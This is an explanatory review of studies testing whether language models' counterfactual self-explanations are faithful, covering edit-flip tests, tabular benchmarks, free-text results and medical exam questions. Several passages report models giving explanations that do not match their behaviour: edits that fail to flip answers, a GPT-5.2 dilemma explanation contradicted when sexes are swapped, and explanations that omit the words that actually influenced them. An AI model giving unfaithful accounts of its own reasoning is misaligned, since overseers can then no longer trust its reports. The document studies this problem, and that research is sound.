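Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed checking a model's counterfactuals about its own predictions by running the model again on the edited input. In their example, a Llama 2 model rejects a biology graduate for a senior programming job. When the user asks for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision, the model changes the degree to computer science. In a new conversation, it accepts the edited résumé. Across four tasks, the largest Llama 2 model passed this check reliably only on film reviews.

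A fuller version of the test has four steps:

1. Give the model the case and record its answer.
2. Ask it to change the case so that it would give the opposite answer.
3. Open a new conversation, present the edited case and repeat the original question. The edit is valid if the model now gives the opposite answer.
4. Search for the smallest edit that changes the answer, and subtract its distance from that of the model's edit. The difference is the excess distance.

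The new conversation is necessary because a model may otherwise repeat the answer the user has just requested. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured this effect in seven models. In one task, they asked each model to alter a school mathematics problem so that the model's answer would become a given number. One Mistral model gave that number for none of its altered problems in a fresh conversation, but for 86% of them when the conversation still included the earlier exchange. For some other models and tasks, including the earlier exchange lowered the success rate.

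The search in the last step is impractical for free text, which allows too many edits. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues made it practical in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) by describing cases with two to four features that each take a limited set of values. Their heart disease task uses age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol, which gives 1,936 possible patients. They collected a model's prediction for every patient so they could look up the nearest one with the opposite prediction. To measure distance, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaged the results, with a change of sex counting as 1.

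### A blood-pressure threshold

Suppose a language model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 150 and a cholesterol level of 240. If only his pressure changes, the model still predicts heart disease at 140 but not at 130 or below. Pressure runs from 110 to 180 in steps of ten, as in the heart disease task, and we assume that no smaller edit flips the prediction. The smallest edit therefore lowers the pressure by 20 out of a range of 70 and leaves the other three features unchanged, so its distance is (20/70)/4, or about 0.07. The table compares it with three other edits the model might write.

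| Edited patient | Distance | Prediction in a fresh conversation | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same man, pressure 130 | 0.07 | No heart disease | 0 |
| Same man, pressure 110 | 0.14 | No heart disease | 0.07 |
| Woman of 30, pressure 110, cholesterol 150 | 0.69 | No heart disease | 0.62 |
| Same man, pressure 140 | 0.04 | Heart disease | – |

Lowering the pressure to 110 is a valid edit, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the prediction would already change at 140, 130 or 120. If treatment is likely to bring the man's pressure down to 130, the doctor doesn't know whether that would be enough.

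Changing him into a healthy young woman is also valid, but it gives the doctor even less information, because almost any sensible classifier would predict no heart disease for her, including one that ignores blood pressure. The edit to 140 is wrong, though it seems the most precise. A doctor who believed it would think the man was closer to the decision boundary than he is.

### Edits that go too far or not far enough

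Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found both kinds of failure in seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3. Besides predicting heart disease, the models used age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and used area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. One prompt asked for any edit that would change the model's answer, and another asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for edits that flipped the prediction.

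| Task | Any edit: flipped | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: flipped | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

An excess distance of 0.36 means the edit went further than the smallest edit that would flip the prediction, by 36% of the greatest possible distance between two cases. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house the task allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases.

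When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the model's prediction. The share that changed it ranged from 10% to 67% across models and tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 highest on income prediction. The successful edits were close to minimal, partly because a tiny edit succeeds mainly when the case is already near the decision boundary. Counting failures, the models found a smallest possible edit in 15% of cases, compared with 3% under the looser prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

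Mayne and colleagues tested whether these failures occur because a model's boundary moves with the wording of the question, which would leave no stable boundary to find. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. They also tested whether the models could calculate the distance. Given four candidates, the three reasoning models picked the nearest in at least 98% of trials, while the others did so in 58% to 72%. Poor arithmetic might therefore explain some failures of the weaker models but not those of o3, which picked the nearest every time.

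The researchers also read 30 of the reasoning texts that one DeepSeek model wrote before giving its edits. The model never explicitly predicted its own answer to the edited case in these texts. It relied instead on general facts, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. Prompting it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The reasoning texts may not reflect everything the model computes, but the small gain suggests that misunderstanding the request is not the only difficulty.

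### Larger models and different prompts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found much higher success rates in free text. The study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how often an edit flipped the model's prediction, how much of the original text the edit kept, and what share of its changes fell in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. The paper calls the flip rate "faithfulness", although a flip doesn't show that every change in the edit contributed to it.

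Model size made the biggest difference. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In the main results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger Llama model did better on all six datasets, although they wrote that smaller models tended to produce more valid edits.

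These flip rates are consistent with the poor results on tables, because Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked. In a sample exchange, a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience becomes one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Replacing one of those complaints might have been enough to change the prediction. The basic prompt also didn't say that "the classifier" was the model itself. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a model that imitates people well, both when it classifies and when it edits, could pass the test without any knowledge of itself.

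Agreement with human evidence also rose with model size. On film reviews, it rose from 33% to 50% for Llama and from 30% to 59% for Qwen. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But a model that has learned which words people find important could edit those words even if its own prediction doesn't depend on them.

The prompt affected the three measures differently. One prompt had the model first list the words responsible for its prediction and then change only some of them. This gave the closest edits, and the best agreement with people, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Kalyvas and colleagues say this prompt made the edits less faithful, but its flip rate averaged 63% over all 20 combinations, against 62% for the basic prompt. Keeping the original prediction in view while the model wrote the edit raised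 the average to 65%. The choice of prompt therefore affected the flip rate far less than model size did.

### Newer models and training

Kalyvas and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not successive generations, so the evidence about newer models comes from a related task. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their answers in ordinary prose. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They helped slightly more than explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer, which may mean that models have some information about their own behavior that other models lack.

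However, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Training can improve a model's guesses about specific edits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that edits prompts and measures how often the answer changes. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Two Qwen models trained on such results became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own answers, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger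 model that read the same conversations. In a separate test on two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own after the same training, so the improvement seems to come from patterns in the results rather than special access to the model's own workings.

A model that can detect an influence on its answer may still not mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and trained two small models to recognise which insertions had changed their answers. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still often omitted the influential words. Rewarding them for mentioning a word if and only if it had changed the answer raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66. None of these three studies tested whether a model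 can write the smallest edit that flips its own answer.

### Medical exam questions

Medical exam questions are a harder test because a model needs medical knowledge to find a suitable edit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different, specified option correct, and then answer the rewritten question. An attempt counted as valid if the model chose the specified option and the change was plausible and limited.

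Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) were valid. In one of them, the medical model MedGemma had chosen a heparin dose of 1,500 units for a patient weighing 50 kg and had to edit the case so that 3,000 units would be correct. It raised the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female and then gave the same answer as before. The answer stayed the same in 57% of the invalid attempts. Another 26% changed too much of the case, and most of the rest restated the desired answer without changing the clinical facts.

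A model's accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to its success with edits. A DeepSeek model answered 82% of the questions correctly but produced valid edits in only 10% of attempts, while MedGemma answered 87% correctly and produced valid edits in 63% of attempts. Some failures may be due to the task, because the specified option was simply the first one that differed from the model's answer, and a small change to the case can't always make that option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgments, and no clinician checked them.

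The researchers also made their own edits by putting phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of the unchanged questions, using two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. The answer differed from the one without a prefix in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rates listed for the individual models range from 16% to 59% and average 36%, so the researchers probably counted changes differently for those rates.

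This is evidence that the answers are sensitive to the added text, but not that race or sex caused the changes. Some prefixes contradicted the case, such as one that introduced a 45-year-old white man before a question about a 25-year-old woman. The models' settings also let answers vary between identical runs, and the 20.3% includes any such variation. A better test would change only the race or sex in the patient's existing description, in cases where neither is medically relevant, and compare the results with repeated runs of the original question.

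The tests also do not show how a model reasons. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues treat a valid edit as a sign of local consistency, not as proof of causal understanding. MedGemma's edit shows that its answer to the heparin question changes when the patient's weight doubles. The model may have multiplied the weight by the other two numbers in the question, or it may have used a learned rule that twice the weight needs twice the dose. Both methods would give 3,000 units. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to test other changes to the numbers or alter values inside the network.
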